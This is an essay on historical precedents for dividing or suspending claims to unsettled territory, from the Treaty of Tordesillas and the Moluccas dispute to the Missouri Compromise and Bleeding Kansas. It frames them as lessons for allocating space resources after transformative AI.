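# Historical precedents for freezing or dividing claims to unsettled territory

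## What are the ways to settle who gets land that nobody has settled?

States have several times had to decide who would own a place before any of them had settled it. Spain and Portugal did so for the Atlantic world in 1494, the United States for its western territories in the nineteenth century, and a much larger group of governments for Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space in the twentieth. Some of these agreements divided the territory at once, while others suspended the rival claims or declared that no state could own the place.

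The same question now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and technology at least as much as the industrial revolution did, brings the resources of the solar system, and later of other stars, within reach in a few decades. People with different moral outlooks would want to do different things with those resources. One group might want to use them to support as many happy lives as possible, and another might want to leave most of them alone. Should these groups agree on their shares early or postpone the decision?

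### Why the choice could come within decades

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues for a short timetable. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the paper estimates that the combined research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. AI's contribution starts from a low base, but once it matches the human contribution, total research effort grows much faster. In the paper's simple model, a century of technological progress in ten years requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold. Because laboratory experiments and drug trials cannot speed up that much, the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold as a rough allowance, and it still rates a century of progress in a decade as more likely than not.

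All of this depends on AI matching human researchers, which is fairly likely within a decade or two, according to the paper. If that happens, and robots can then build factories and more robots without human labor, industrial output could double every few years or even months.

People in an economy growing like that would soon look beyond Earth for energy, because most of it is elsewhere. The paper puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at around two billionths, though the geometry gives a smaller share, about one part in 2.2 billion. The paper estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. But at today's rate of energy use, humanity would need roughly ten million years to supply that energy, so large-scale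 industry in space would have to come first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrived first could stay, and the first allocation would become a lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes. *Space governance*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar scenario in which self-copying probes leave Earth in one short burst and settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. The profile calls its case very speculative, which seems right because nobody has built such a probe. The claim about defence is also a guess, since it concerns weapons that do not exist.

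### Early shares or a later decision

The main argument for agreeing early is that it could prevent a race. A country can turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting one by taking territory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Russia, which grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. An agreement made well in advance could give countries that are behind a reason to cooperate and leave the leader with less to gain from seizing land. 80,000 Hours adds that commercial and military motives for going into space may make it impossible to get enough international agreement for a long delay. It mentions allocating property in advance as one alternative.

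However, some worry that people would be dividing something they barely understand, based on the moral views they happen to hold at the time. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that developing space soon after an AI boom could lock in current values. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, criticizes a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over galaxies.

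Postponement has critics too. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would put off irreversible choices while it thinks about its values, and "viatopia", a proposed halfway state from which society could still steer towards a very good future. It argues that these ideas "sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism when implemented", and that adapting existing liberal institutions would work better.

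Earlier governments, with less at stake, could also either divide unsettled land early or defer its allocation. Deferral here means any arrangement that deliberately leaves the final allocation to a later decision. Governments have tried both, but to judge the results we need to know what happens when there is no agreement at all.

### The default rules

Terra nullius, Latin for "nobody's land", is land under no state's sovereignty. A state can acquire it through effective occupation, which means actually controlling the land. Discovering it or drawing a line around it is not enough. A state can control land without settling it. *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty* (Crawford, 2019) explains that tribunals look for an intention to act as sovereign and some real exercise of authority, and that they require less exercise of authority in remote places than in populated ones.

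The best-known case concerns Palmas, an isolated island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Spanish sailors probably saw it in 1526. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in a treaty whose boundary included Palmas, and in 1906 a visiting American general found that the Netherlands considered the island Dutch. Both governments submitted the dispute to a Swiss arbitrator, Max Huber, who awarded the island to the Netherlands in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928).

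Huber reasoned that seeing an island gave Spain at most an "inchoate", or incomplete, title, which it had to complete by effectively occupying the island within a reasonable period. Spain had not done so. Even if sixteenth-century law had treated a sighting as full ownership, Spain had to keep meeting the law's conditions as they changed, and by the nineteenth century these included effective control. The treaty of 1898 did not give the United States title, because Spain could not transfer rights it did not have and two states cannot sign away the rights of a third. The United States had sent the Dutch the text in 1899 and they had not objected, but Huber held that silence alone could not deprive a sovereign of its territory.

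The award also gives some support to drawing lines. Huber wrote that neighbouring states may fix limits by treaty, even through the interior of scarcely explored continents, and that each can then keep the other out of its part. Such a line can bind the states that agreed to it but does little against other states.

A state can sometimes gain title to land with very little control over it. Crawford gives the example of Clipperton Island, over which a French lieutenant proclaimed sovereignty in 1858. France then did nothing there until 1897, when one of its ships found three Americans collecting guano. Mexico sent a gunboat and claimed the island through an old Spanish discovery, but the arbitrator still found for France. When so little control is required, a small early act can greatly strengthen a claim. A state that goes on working in a contested place may also be building up its title,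 so an agreement to suspend the dispute has to say that such work does not strengthen any claim.

The high seas are treated differently, as a res communis, a "thing common to all" that any state may use but none may annex. Capurso (2022) finds that the Moon has the same status in law, which combines free access and use with a ban on appropriation. This status includes no rule for sharing, so a trawler keeps the fish it catches, subject to any applicable conservation agreements, and a country without trawlers gets nothing. *The Maps of International Law* (2014) notes that Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who wrote the classic defence of free seas, was working for the Dutch East India Company at the time. The company had ships and wanted to trade in places where the Portuguese opposed its presence.

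Lawyers have not always distinguished between the two Latin terms. The Advocate (2022), a Canadian legal journal, describes an early writer about the Arctic island of Spitsbergen who used "terra nullius" for territory that states had agreed to keep in common, and who knew that people lived there.

### Four ways to replace the defaults

Agreements have changed these default rules in four main ways:

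- Division assigns parts of a territory to named parties before they have settled it. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and took one side each.
- A freeze, or suspension of claims, neither recognises nor cancels existing claims, and it stops anyone from strengthening them or making new ones. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 does this to the claims of seven states.
- Non-appropriation is a rule that no state may acquire sovereignty over a place at all. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies it to the Moon and everything beyond.
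- Common heritage is a legal status under which a place and its resources belong to humankind as a whole, with joint management and a duty to share the benefits. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 gives this status to "the Area", the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction.

These approaches differ in how much they settle. Division fully settles ownership, at least between the parties, while a freeze leaves it unsettled and lets every claimant go on believing that it is right. Non-appropriation rules out sovereignty but leaves open whether a company may mine ore and keep it. Common heritage covers the ore too, but it needs an institution to license mining and share out the proceeds, and someone has to fund that institution before there are any proceeds.

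A freeze always defers the decision on who owns the land. The other two alternatives to division defer a decision only when the parties settle the status of a place and leave the rules for using it to later talks. Some agreements include a trigger, an event or date that starts the postponed talks or ends a ban. Without a trigger, the interim rules can last indefinitely, which may suit whoever benefits from them.

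### "Unsettled" land with people on it

Unlike the Moon and the deep seabed, the Americas were inhabited when governments divided them in 1494 and in the nineteenth century, and those governments mostly disregarded the people living there. Crawford writes that terra nullius came to justify the colonisation of large inhabited areas through a theory of European supremacy. Effective occupation has a similar bias, because it counts acts of state administration but generally not local people's use of their own land. In the Palmas arbitration, for example, the Dutch case relied on contracts with native princes, but the terms of the arbitration only allowed a finding that the island was American or Dutch.

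The law later changed, long after Western Sahara and Australia had been colonised. In 1975 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion, *Western Sahara*, on the former Spanish colony. *The Maps of International Law* quotes the court's finding that states in the late nineteenth century had not regarded land as terra nullius where tribes with a social and political organisation lived, and had generally acquired such land through agreements with local rulers. Australia's High Court recognised native title to land in 1992.

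An outsider is a state or group that an arrangement affects but that had no part in making it. In 1494, the outsiders included the peoples of the Americas and the rival European powers that were not invited to the talks. A division of space could also have outsiders, even though nobody lives there as far as anyone knows. It could leave out most of the world's countries, and perhaps also the digital minds that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts societies will create before they agree on whether such minds have rights.

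### Five tests of whether an arrangement held up

It is easy to call a treaty a success because it is still in force, or a failure because somebody broke it. Five separate questions give a better picture:

1. Did the parties comply with it?
2. Did outsiders respect it?
3. Did it last?
4. Did it survive once the territory became worth taking?
5. Could the parties change it by agreed means?

An invented case shows how two kingdoms can honor a division of land and still lose some of it to a third. The two kingdoms sign a treaty dividing an empty island down the middle. Both keep to the line for ninety years, which is easy because only moss grows there. Then a surveyor finds copper in the northern half. The southern kingdom stays on its own side, as it promised, but a third kingdom, which never signed the treaty, lands miners in the north and refuses to leave. The two signatories then use the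 treaty's amendment clause to redraw their line and share what remains.

This treaty passes on compliance, duration and change by agreed means, but fails with outsiders and when the territory becomes valuable. If the surveyor had never gone there, the treaty would have looked like a complete success, even though the fourth test should have been marked "untested". Real territories can also become valuable, and Crawford lists the new capacity to exploit areas once thought barren or inaccessible among the reasons to expect more territorial disputes. Ninety peaceful years on a worthless island are therefore weak evidence of how the same treaty would work on a valuable one.

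## Did the line that Spain and Portugal drew in 1494 hold?

The line held for about 25 years, largely because Spanish and Portuguese ships were heading in opposite directions. The two countries then met in the Spice Islands of Southeast Asia. Nobody could work out which side of the line the islands were on, and Portugal ended the dispute by paying Spain. Each country also took land on the other's side, and in 1750 they agreed to drop the line. France, England and the Dutch had never accepted it.

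### The pope's line

In March 1493, Christopher Columbus stopped in Lisbon on his way home from his first voyage for Ferdinand and Isabella, the joint rulers of Spain. King John II of Portugal therefore learned of the new islands early, and he claimed them for himself. He relied on a 1479 treaty with Spain and on a 1481 papal bull (a formal decree of the pope) that confirmed Portugal's claim to lands south of the Canary Islands. He also told Ferdinand and Isabella that he was preparing a fleet to take possession. They warned him to keep away and invited him to send negotiators.

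Meanwhile Spain's monarchs asked for the pope's support. Alexander VI, who came from Valencia, in Spain, took their side. In *The Papal bull Inter Caetera Alexander VI May 4 1493*, he drew a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues (roughly 600 kilometres) west and south of "any of the islands commonly known as the Azores and Cape Verde", and granted Spain the lands beyond it. He exempted lands that a Christian ruler already held at Christmas 1492, and he threatened trespassers with automatic excommunication.

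The line in the papal bull had no definite position because it was measured from both the Azores and the Cape Verde islands, and the westernmost of the Azores lies about six degrees farther west than the westernmost Cape Verde island. The line also seems to have been an afterthought. The website Doctrine of Discovery notes that the version of the bull dated 3 May has no line, and that the version dated 4 May was probably written months later.

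In September 1493 another bull extended Spain's rights as far as India. According to EBSCO's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, it also denied John any land that Portugal did not already hold. John then bargained directly with Ferdinand and Isabella. The historian Edward Gaylord Bourne describes what each side wanted in his introduction to Blair and Robertson's *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (2004), a collection of translated documents first published in 1903. John thought that a line only 100 leagues out left his ships too little sea room on their voyages around Africa. Ferdinand and Isabella could be generous because Columbus had estimated that his islands lay more than 900 leagues west of the Canaries. They agreed to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, which they believed was about halfway to the new lands.

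When Spain and Portugal agreed on the line in 1494, neither gave up anything it was known to want. The South American mainland extends east of the line, but the Portuguese navigator Pedro Álvares Cabral did not land there until 1500. Some historians suspect that the Portuguese already knew about it in 1494.

### What the two sides promised

Negotiators signed the treaty in Tordesillas, Spain, on 7 June 1494. According to the English text, University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, lands that Portugal found east of the line would "pertain forever" to Portugal, and lands that Spain found west of it would pertain forever to Spain. Neither country could send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If a crew found land on the wrong side, its rulers had to hand it over immediately. Spanish ships had to cross Portuguese waters to reach the west, so the treaty let them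 pass freely if they kept to a direct course.

Columbus was away on his second voyage during the negotiations, and nobody at Tordesillas knew what he might have found. The negotiators therefore set a cut-off date of 20 June, 13 days after the signing. Spain could keep anything its ships had found by then in the last 120 leagues before the line. Anything in the first 250 leagues would go to Portugal regardless of who had found it.

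To keep the pope from undoing the treaty, both delegations also swore on the Gospels not to ask him to release them from it, and not to use a release if he offered one. They did ask him to approve the treaty, and a later pope, Julius II, did so in 1506.

Spain and Portugal had not determined where the line lay, so they planned a joint voyage to find it. Within ten months each side would send one or two small ships to Gran Canaria, with equal numbers of pilots, astrologers and sailors, some of them travelling on the other side's ships. The ships would sail to the Cape Verde Islands and then due west for 370 leagues, "measured as the said persons shall agree". The two sides would sign a record of the result, which would then count as "a perpetual mark and bound". If the line crossed land, they would put up a tower there and a row of markers behind it.

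The ships that were meant to mark the line never sailed. The two crowns extended the deadline in 1495, and then, according to Harrisse in *The Diplomatic History of America* (1897), nobody raised the subject again for at least ten years. Mapmakers ignored an order to draw the line on their charts. Harrisse doubts that the experts could have placed it accurately anyway. Half a century later, Spain's chief pilot was still recommending a method of finding longitude that could have been wrong by 60 degrees. But accuracy was not really needed, because a tower on the Brazilian coast would have settled where the border began, even in the wrong place, if both sides had signed an agreement to it.

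### How far is 370 leagues?

Without a tower to mark the line, anyone who wanted to find it had to calculate it. The treaty did not specify the length of a league or which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from, and the islands span nearly three degrees of longitude. People also disagreed about the size of the Earth.

Harrisse collected the period's estimates of where the line fell. In 1495 Jaime Ferrer, a Catalan expert whom Ferdinand and Isabella consulted, started from the central island of the Cape Verde Islands, which Harrisse takes to be Fogo, at about 24.4 degrees west of Greenwich. Ferrer reckoned that a degree of longitude at that latitude, 15 degrees north, contained 20⅝ leagues. The treaty's 370 leagues therefore came to 17.9 degrees, which he rounded to 18. That puts the line at 42.4 degrees west.

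In 1518 the Spanish geographer Martín Fernández de Enciso estimated a degree at the equator at 16⅔ leagues. Degrees of longitude get shorter towards the poles, so at 15 degrees north his figure falls to 16.1. At that length, 370 leagues span 23 degrees, which moves the line to 47.4 degrees west. In 1524 Fernando Columbus, the explorer's son, proposed an even smaller Earth, with about 14⅙ leagues to an equatorial degree. From the same starting island, that figure moves the line to 51.5 degrees west.

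| Estimate | Leagues per degree at 15° N | 370 leagues in degrees | Position of the line in Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferrer, 1495 | 20.6 | 18 | 42.4° W, about 40 miles east of Rio de Janeiro |
| Enciso, 1518 | 16.1 | 23 | 47.4° W, a little east of the Pará river's mouth |
| Fernando Columbus, 1524 | 13.7 | 27 | 51.5° W, west of the whole mouth of the Amazon |

Ferrer's line is about 550 kilometres from Enciso's and about 1,000 from Fernando Columbus's. The site of Rio de Janeiro is Spanish by Ferrer's figures but well inside Portuguese territory by Enciso's.

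Ferrer and Enciso placed the line differently only because they disagreed about the size of the Earth, which Ferrer made 21% too large and Enciso 8% too small. By Harrisse's figures, both men used a league of about 6.15 kilometres, which makes 370 leagues about 2,280 kilometres. If a ship had been able to measure that distance exactly, both would have accepted a spot near 45.6 degrees west on a modern map.

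Real maps varied even more than this. Harrisse places the line on the Cantino map, a Portuguese chart of 1502, at 42.5 degrees west. On the maps of Diego Ribeiro, a cartographer to the Spanish crown, it is at about 49.8 degrees, some 800 kilometres farther west. Ribeiro's line gave Portugal more of Brazil even though he worked for Spain, and part of the reason may be where the line would fall on the other side of the world.

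### The dispute over the Spice Islands

The negotiators of 1494 wrote nothing about the far side of the globe. Bourne thinks they meant Portugal to explore eastwards and Spain westwards, and that if the two countries ever met, the first to discover a place would own it. *El Tratado de Tordesillas* (2017), an article on legal history, finds that interpretations of the treaty changed markedly in the early sixteenth century as mapmaking developed.

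Portugal conquered the trading port of Malacca in 1511 and reached the Moluccas, the only source of cloves, in 1512. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese navigator who had moved to Spain, argued that these islands lay so far east that they were probably in Spain's half of the world. His argument assumed that the line continued around the globe. Magellan died on the voyage there, but his ships arrived in November 1521.

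If the line was a full circle around the globe, moving it west in the Atlantic also moved it west in Asia. That shift gave Portugal more of Brazil but could leave the Moluccas to Spain. According to an editor's note from the Habele Institute, Portugal overlooked this when it asked for the extra 270 leagues. Some Spaniards missed it too. In 1518 Alonso de Zuazo wrote to King Charles I of Spain that Portugal was entitled to at most 30 leagues of Brazil and was occupying over 200, and that Malacca also rightfully belonged to Spain. Harrisse points out that the two claims were incompatible.

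In February 1524 the two crowns agreed to hold talks and to freeze trading expeditions to the Moluccas until the end of May. The experts would investigate "without any prejudice to the rights of ownership and possession of either side". Each crown appointed three lawyers, three astrologers and three pilots. They met on a bridge over the border river between Badajoz, in Spain, and Elvas, in Portugal, and then alternated between the two towns.

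The records, which Blair and Robertson translate, show that the two sides got stuck on procedure. The lawyers spent seven weeks arguing about which side was the plaintiff. Portugal's lawyers said that Spain should sue because Portugal had held the islands for more than ten years. Spain's lawyers replied that Portugal had started the whole business. The astrologers and pilots first lost time over a Spanish delegate whom the Portuguese considered a traitor. Then the Portuguese took 11 days to vote on the order in which to discuss three preliminary questions.

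When Spain and Portugal did discuss which of the Cape Verde islands to measure the line from, Spain wanted Santo Antão, the westernmost, and Portugal wanted Sal and Boa Vista, in the east. Each side's choice would have lost it land in Brazil, but both cared more about strengthening their claims to the Moluccas, the source of cloves, on the other side of the world.

On 28 May the Spanish and Portuguese compared globes. The Moluccas were 137 degrees east of Sal on the Portuguese globe and 183 degrees east on the Spanish one. The 1494 line, continued around the other side of the world, would have been roughly 155 degrees east of Sal, so each globe put the islands in its owner's half. The Spaniards pointed out that the eastward and westward distances to the islands must add up to 360 degrees. Their own westward figure of 177 and Portugal's eastward figure of 137 fell 46 degrees short, and they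 concluded that the Portuguese had shortened the eastern route.

In fact, the Moluccas are about 150 degrees east of Sal. Portugal's estimate was off by 13 degrees and Spain's by 33, because the Pacific was much wider than Spain thought. The Portuguese now said that all the globes were probably wrong and proposed measuring longitude by the Moon and by eclipses. The Spaniards called this another delay and refused an extension. They had some reason to be suspicious, but the proposal was a good one. Astronomers made the lunar method work at sea, though only in the eighteenth century.

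The freeze ended with the talks. In 1525 Spain sent seven ships and 450 men to colonise the islands, and they built a fort on Tidore, close to the Portuguese fort on Ternate. The two sides fought for years.

Spain and Portugal settled their dispute over the Moluccas with the Treaty of Zaragoza in April 1529. By then Charles of Spain and John III of Portugal had married each other's sisters. Charles also needed money for a war against France, and his sailors had not found a way back across the Pacific. John paid him 350,000 gold ducats, and they drew a second line 17 degrees east of the Moluccas, with Portugal's side to the west. Charles could cancel the sale at any time by returning the money, which would restore both sides' earlier rights. This option let him sell the islands without admitting that they had never been his, and he never used it.

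The Moluccas were probably already Portugal's under the 1494 line when it paid Spain 350,000 ducats for them in 1529. Of the positions that Harrisse accepts for the Atlantic line, Ribeiro's is the farthest west and so the best for Spain in Asia. Even with the line there, the opposite meridian passes about three degrees east of the Moluccas, which leaves them in Portugal's half. But nobody could have proved this in 1529, and the payment ended the fighting.

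The treaty left the Atlantic line as vague as before. Harrisse calculates that the new Pacific line, if continued around the globe, would have passed through the sea just east of Brazil, leaving Portugal no part of South America.

### Settling on the wrong side

The Philippines lie well west of the Zaragoza line, on the Portuguese side. By 1542 Charles had nevertheless decided to colonise them, expecting little protest because the islands had no spices. Spain established a settlement there in 1565 and founded Manila in 1571, with limited opposition from Portugal.

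In South America, the Portuguese crossed the line. From 1580 to 1640 one king ruled both countries, so the border mattered less, and settlers from Brazil moved far inland. Spain, whose main interests were in Mexico and Peru, did little to stop them. According to Princeton University Library, the line was neither defined in degrees of longitude nor strictly enforced. By the eighteenth century, Portugal held much of the Amazon basin.

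The two crowns finally recognised this in the Treaty of Madrid, signed on 13 January 1750. Its basic rule was uti possidetis (Latin for "as you possess"), meaning that each side would generally keep the land it actually held. They set aside the line of 1494 and, as Harrisse notes, renounced imaginary lines of demarcation altogether. Spain kept the Philippines and Portugal kept the Amazon, the largest areas each had taken on the other's side of the line. Portugal also agreed to exchange Colonia del Sacramento, its outpost across the River Plate from Buenos Aires, for seven mission settlements east of the Uruguay River.

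The swap went badly, and on 12 February 1761 the two crowns annulled the treaty. More fighting followed over Colonia and the south of Brazil. In the Treaty of San Ildefonso of 1777, Spain kept both Colonia and the missions. Elsewhere the border largely followed the one drawn at Madrid, so Portugal kept most of its gains in the interior. The lasting division of South America was based mainly on where people had settled, which is close to what the default rule of effective occupation would have produced.

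### Those who had not signed

Other European rulers had little reason to respect a bargain that gave them nothing. *Line of Demarcation (1493)*, an encyclopedia entry, records that the English rejected the pope's authority in the matter. The Reformation cannot explain this, because England was still Catholic when John Cabot crossed the Atlantic for its king in 1497. King Francis I of France, also a Catholic, asked to see the clause in "Adam's will" that excluded him. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* traces the treaty's nickname to this remark.

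France and Spain never settled their dispute over the Americas in writing. When they made peace in Europe in 1559, they agreed only orally that clashes beyond certain lines in the Atlantic would not break the peace. By then French colonists had settled in the bay of Rio de Janeiro, and Portugal did not drive them out until 1567. The Dutch did more damage to Portugal's claims. They began taking the Moluccas from Portugal in 1605 and held part of northeastern Brazil from 1630 to 1654.

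Grotius also argued the Dutch case in *The Free Sea* (1609). He wrote that Portugal could not own the East Indies by discovery, because people with their own rulers and laws already lived there. Nor could it own them by gift of the pope, who did not rule the whole world and could not give away what wasn't his. At most, the pope had settled a quarrel between Spain and Portugal, which did not bind anyone else. Grotius also argued that nobody can occupy the ocean, and that one ship's passage leaves it just as usable for the next. He was defending his employer's trade, but his point about third parties does not depend on that. The arbitrator in the Palmas case applied much the same principle to the treaty between Spain and the United States.

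World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that the treaty took no account of local populations or their borders. The papal bull had exempted land held by Christian rulers, but there were none in the Americas. In the Moluccas, the ruler of Ternate had licensed the Portuguese fort, and the Spaniards had theirs on the rival island of Tidore. Neither island's ruler was a party to the sale of 1529.

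In 1750 the Guaraní living in the seven missions that Spain had promised to Portugal were required to move across the river. Many refused, and Spanish and Portuguese troops fought together to remove them in a war that lasted until 1756.

### Did the treaty keep the peace?

Of the five tests, the treaty did best on change by agreed means. The parties had sworn to keep the line forever and had written no procedure for amending it, yet they negotiated new terms in 1529, 1750 and 1777. It also lasted 256 years on paper. Compliance was weaker. Both sides mostly stayed out of each other's waters until about 1520, but they failed at the outset to send the joint voyage and later settled wherever the other was not paying attention. Outsiders ignored the line when they were strong enough. The test of value came early, when the two sides fought over the Moluccas and their cloves despite having agreed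 on a division.

The treaty arguably prevented a wider war. Spain and Portugal had fought from 1475 to 1479, and in 1493 John II of Portugal was threatening to send a fleet. After Tordesillas, the two countries did not go to war in Europe for 86 years, until Philip II of Spain claimed the Portuguese throne in 1580, a dispute unrelated to the line. The fighting in the Moluccas did not spread, and it ended when Portugal bought out Spain's claim.

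On a less generous reading, the line held only where neither side wanted to cross it. Portugal wanted the route around Africa and Spain wanted the islands in the west, so for a generation the treaty required little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Where one side did cross the line, the other had little reason to object, because the Philippines had no spices and the interior of Brazil was far from the silver of Peru. Royal marriages and Charles's wars with France also help to explain the long peace in Europe.

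The treaty's defenders have a good case for 1493 and 1494, when there was a real threat of war and the negotiations ended it. The dispute over the Moluccas after 1520 is harder to count in the treaty's favour. Portuguese ships had reached the islands nine years before Spanish ones, so Spain would have had a very weak claim under a simple rule of first discovery. Charles V had a claim to fight for, and later to sell, because the line was extended around the globe and nobody could measure where it fell on the far side.

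## What happened when the American West was divided between slavery and free labour?

In 1820 Congress drew a line on the map that kept slavery out of much of the country's western land. It repealed the line in 1854 and left the question of slavery to the settlers in each territory. Armed Missourians took over the first elections in Kansas, the settlers formed two rival governments, and by 1861 the whole country was at war.

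Congress allowed slavery on one side of a line in the West and banned it on the other, but it did not divide the land itself between the free states and the slave states. The federal government claimed all of the West, and any white American could move to any part of it. Spain and Portugal, by contrast, had each received land at Tordesillas and could try to keep the other out. A rule about what people can do in a territory depends on those who arrive later, because they may vote to change it.

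### The Ohio River

In 1787 Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance for the land between the Ohio and Mississippi rivers. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Northwest Ordinance, 13 July 1787* (2020) explains that the territory would become three to five states, each of which could apply to join the Union on equal terms once it had 60,000 people. Article 6 banned slavery there but let slaveholders recover people who escaped into the territory.

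Nathan Dane of Massachusetts drafted Article 6 of the Northwest Ordinance, which banned slavery, but left it out at first because most of the states attending were Southern. He proposed it again on the last day. All eight states present voted for the Ordinance, and Macmillan's *The Northwest Ordinance and Slavery* lists Virginia, both Carolinas and Georgia among them.

These states had reasons to agree. Finkelman (1986), in *Slavery and the Northwest Ordinance*, argues that a ban only north of the Ohio seemed to leave the land to the south open to slavery. In 1784, Congress had rejected a plan to end slavery in all the western territories after 1800. The ordinance's clause on escaped slaves was also the first important protection the national government gave to slavery.

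The Ordinance freed nobody immediately. Slavery lingered in Illinois for decades, and its supporters narrowly failed to write it into the state constitution. But the ban discouraged slaveholders from moving in, and in time most of the region's white voters were hostile to slavery. Five free states came out of the territory.

### The line at 36°30′

The next dispute was over the Louisiana Purchase, the land west of the Mississippi that the United States had bought from France in 1803. By the end of 1819 there were eleven free states and eleven slave states, and Missouri wanted to join the Union as a slave state.

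Both sides worried about control of Congress. Seats in the House of Representatives depend on population, and according to Lehman and Phelps's *Missouri Compromise of 1820*, the slave states feared being outvoted because they had far fewer white people. In the Senate, every state has two seats. As long as there were equal numbers of slave and free states, Southern senators could block any antislavery bill that the House passed, and Northern senators could stop the South from opening more land to slavery. Admitting Missouri alone, as a slave state, would have given the slave states a Senate majority of 24 seats to 22. Congress therefore also admitted Maine, until then part of Massachusetts, as a free state.

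The Missouri act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Missouri Compromise (1820)*, "forever prohibited" slavery in the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′, except in Missouri itself. That line forms most of Missouri's southern border. Slaveholders could still recover people who escaped across it. New states south of the line could join the Union with or without slavery, according to Teaching American History.

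Although the ban was supposed to last "forever", it was an ordinary statute that a majority in Congress could repeal. Southerners also denied that a ban on slavery in a territory could bind it once it became a state. The line nevertheless lasted until 1854. It was easy to respect for most of that time because few settlers had gone beyond Iowa and Missouri. Congress also kept the Senate balanced between slave and free states, for example by admitting Arkansas with slavery in 1836 and Michigan without it in 1837.

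### Land outside the bargain

The ban of 1820 applied only to land bought from France. In 1845 the United States annexed Texas as a slave state, and Congress extended the line across it, although nearly all of Texas lies south of it. In 1848, after a war, Mexico gave up California and most of the land between it and Texas. The House had already voted to ban slavery in any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate had refused. Later that year the Senate voted to extend the line to the Pacific, and the House refused.

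Gold then brought so many people to California that it asked to join as a free state. Congress agreed in the Compromise of 1850, and California's admission ended the balance in the Senate. In return the South got a much harsher law on escaped slaves, under which federal officers could order Northern citizens to help catch them. Congress let New Mexico and Utah decide whether to become free or slave states. This policy, known as popular sovereignty, had been that of Lewis Cass, the Democratic candidate for president in 1848.

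Popular sovereignty soon replaced the line. Stephen Douglas, who chaired the Senate's committee on territories, wanted to open the land west of Missouri and Iowa to settlement. The historian Nicole Etcheson explains that Southerners in Congress had no interest in setting up territories that would become free states under the line, so his bills failed. In January 1854 a Southern senator, Archibald Dixon, proposed letting slaveholders in as if the ban on slavery had never existed. According to a history on KSGenWeb, Douglas took his bill back to committee and returned with a version that created two territories, Kansas and Nebraska, and repealed the ban.

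The Kansas–Nebraska Act, as reproduced on the history website House Divided, left the people of each territory "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way". This deferred the decision on slavery but did not freeze the two sides' positions, because each could improve its chances by bringing in more voters than the other.

### The race to Kansas

Slaveholders in western Missouri had a lot at stake in Kansas. *Bogus Legislature*, from Civil War on the Western Border, notes that Missouri already bordered two free states, Illinois and Iowa, and that a third would make slavery less secure in Missouri. In New England, opponents of slavery formed a company to help settlers move to Kansas.

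Nobody had settled who counted as a resident. In 1820 Congress had required three months' residence from the voters who chose Missouri's constitutional convention. In Kansas there was no minimum. Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855* describes a broadside which argued that a man's presence in the territory on election day was all the proof he needed. In November 1854, Missourians cast at least 1,700 illegal ballots in the election of a delegate to Congress. They returned in greater numbers on 30 March 1855, when Kansas elected its first legislature. Cutler, in *History of the State of Kansas*, reprints the findings of a congressional committee:

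| Place | Voters in the census | Votes cast | Legal votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence | 369 | 1,034 | 232 |
| Leavenworth | 385 | 964 | 150 |
| Marysville | 24 | 328 | 7 |
| All of Kansas | 2,905 | 6,307 | 1,410 |

More than three-quarters of the votes were illegal. At Bloomington, hundreds of armed Missourians told the election judges to let them vote without swearing that they lived there. When two judges refused, the men smashed the window, levered up a corner of the log house and dropped it, and gave the judges five minutes to resign or die. Some Missourians justified this by saying that Northerners had also sent people to vote.

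That complaint had some basis. A 1918 history on KSGenWeb concludes that the New England company probably did import voters. The committee's figures also suggest that Northerners voted illegally, because free-state candidates received 253 votes in Lawrence, more than the total number of legal votes there. In *Speech of Hon. Alexander H. Stephens, of Georgia*, the congressman conceded that there had probably been many illegal votes but denied that they had decided the election.

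The result of a fair vote is hard to guess. Free-state candidates received 791 votes across Kansas, which would be 56% of the legal votes if all 791 were legal. But fewer than half of the voters in the census cast a legal vote, and many had stayed away out of fear.

The new Kansas legislature legalised slavery. *Liberty Equality Power* (Murrin 1999) records that it also authorised the death penalty for helping a slave escape. When the governor asked President Franklin Pierce to annul the election, Pierce dismissed him. By the autumn, free-state settlers were the majority. They wrote their own constitution and elected their own governor, so the territory had two governments by January 1856.

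The worst violence came in 1856. In May a proslavery posse ransacked Lawrence, and the abolitionist John Brown led a party that murdered five proslavery settlers at Pottawatomie Creek. An official commission later put the deaths at more than 200. Watts (1995), in *How Bloody Was Bleeding Kansas?*, reviewed the records and found 157 violent deaths between 1854 and 1861. He attributes 56 of them mainly to politics or slavery, and 38 of those occurred in 1856. The 56 included 30 people from the proslavery side and 24 from the antislavery side. Watts adds that politics may have contributed to another 25 deaths, so his count of political killings depends on how he judges motives.

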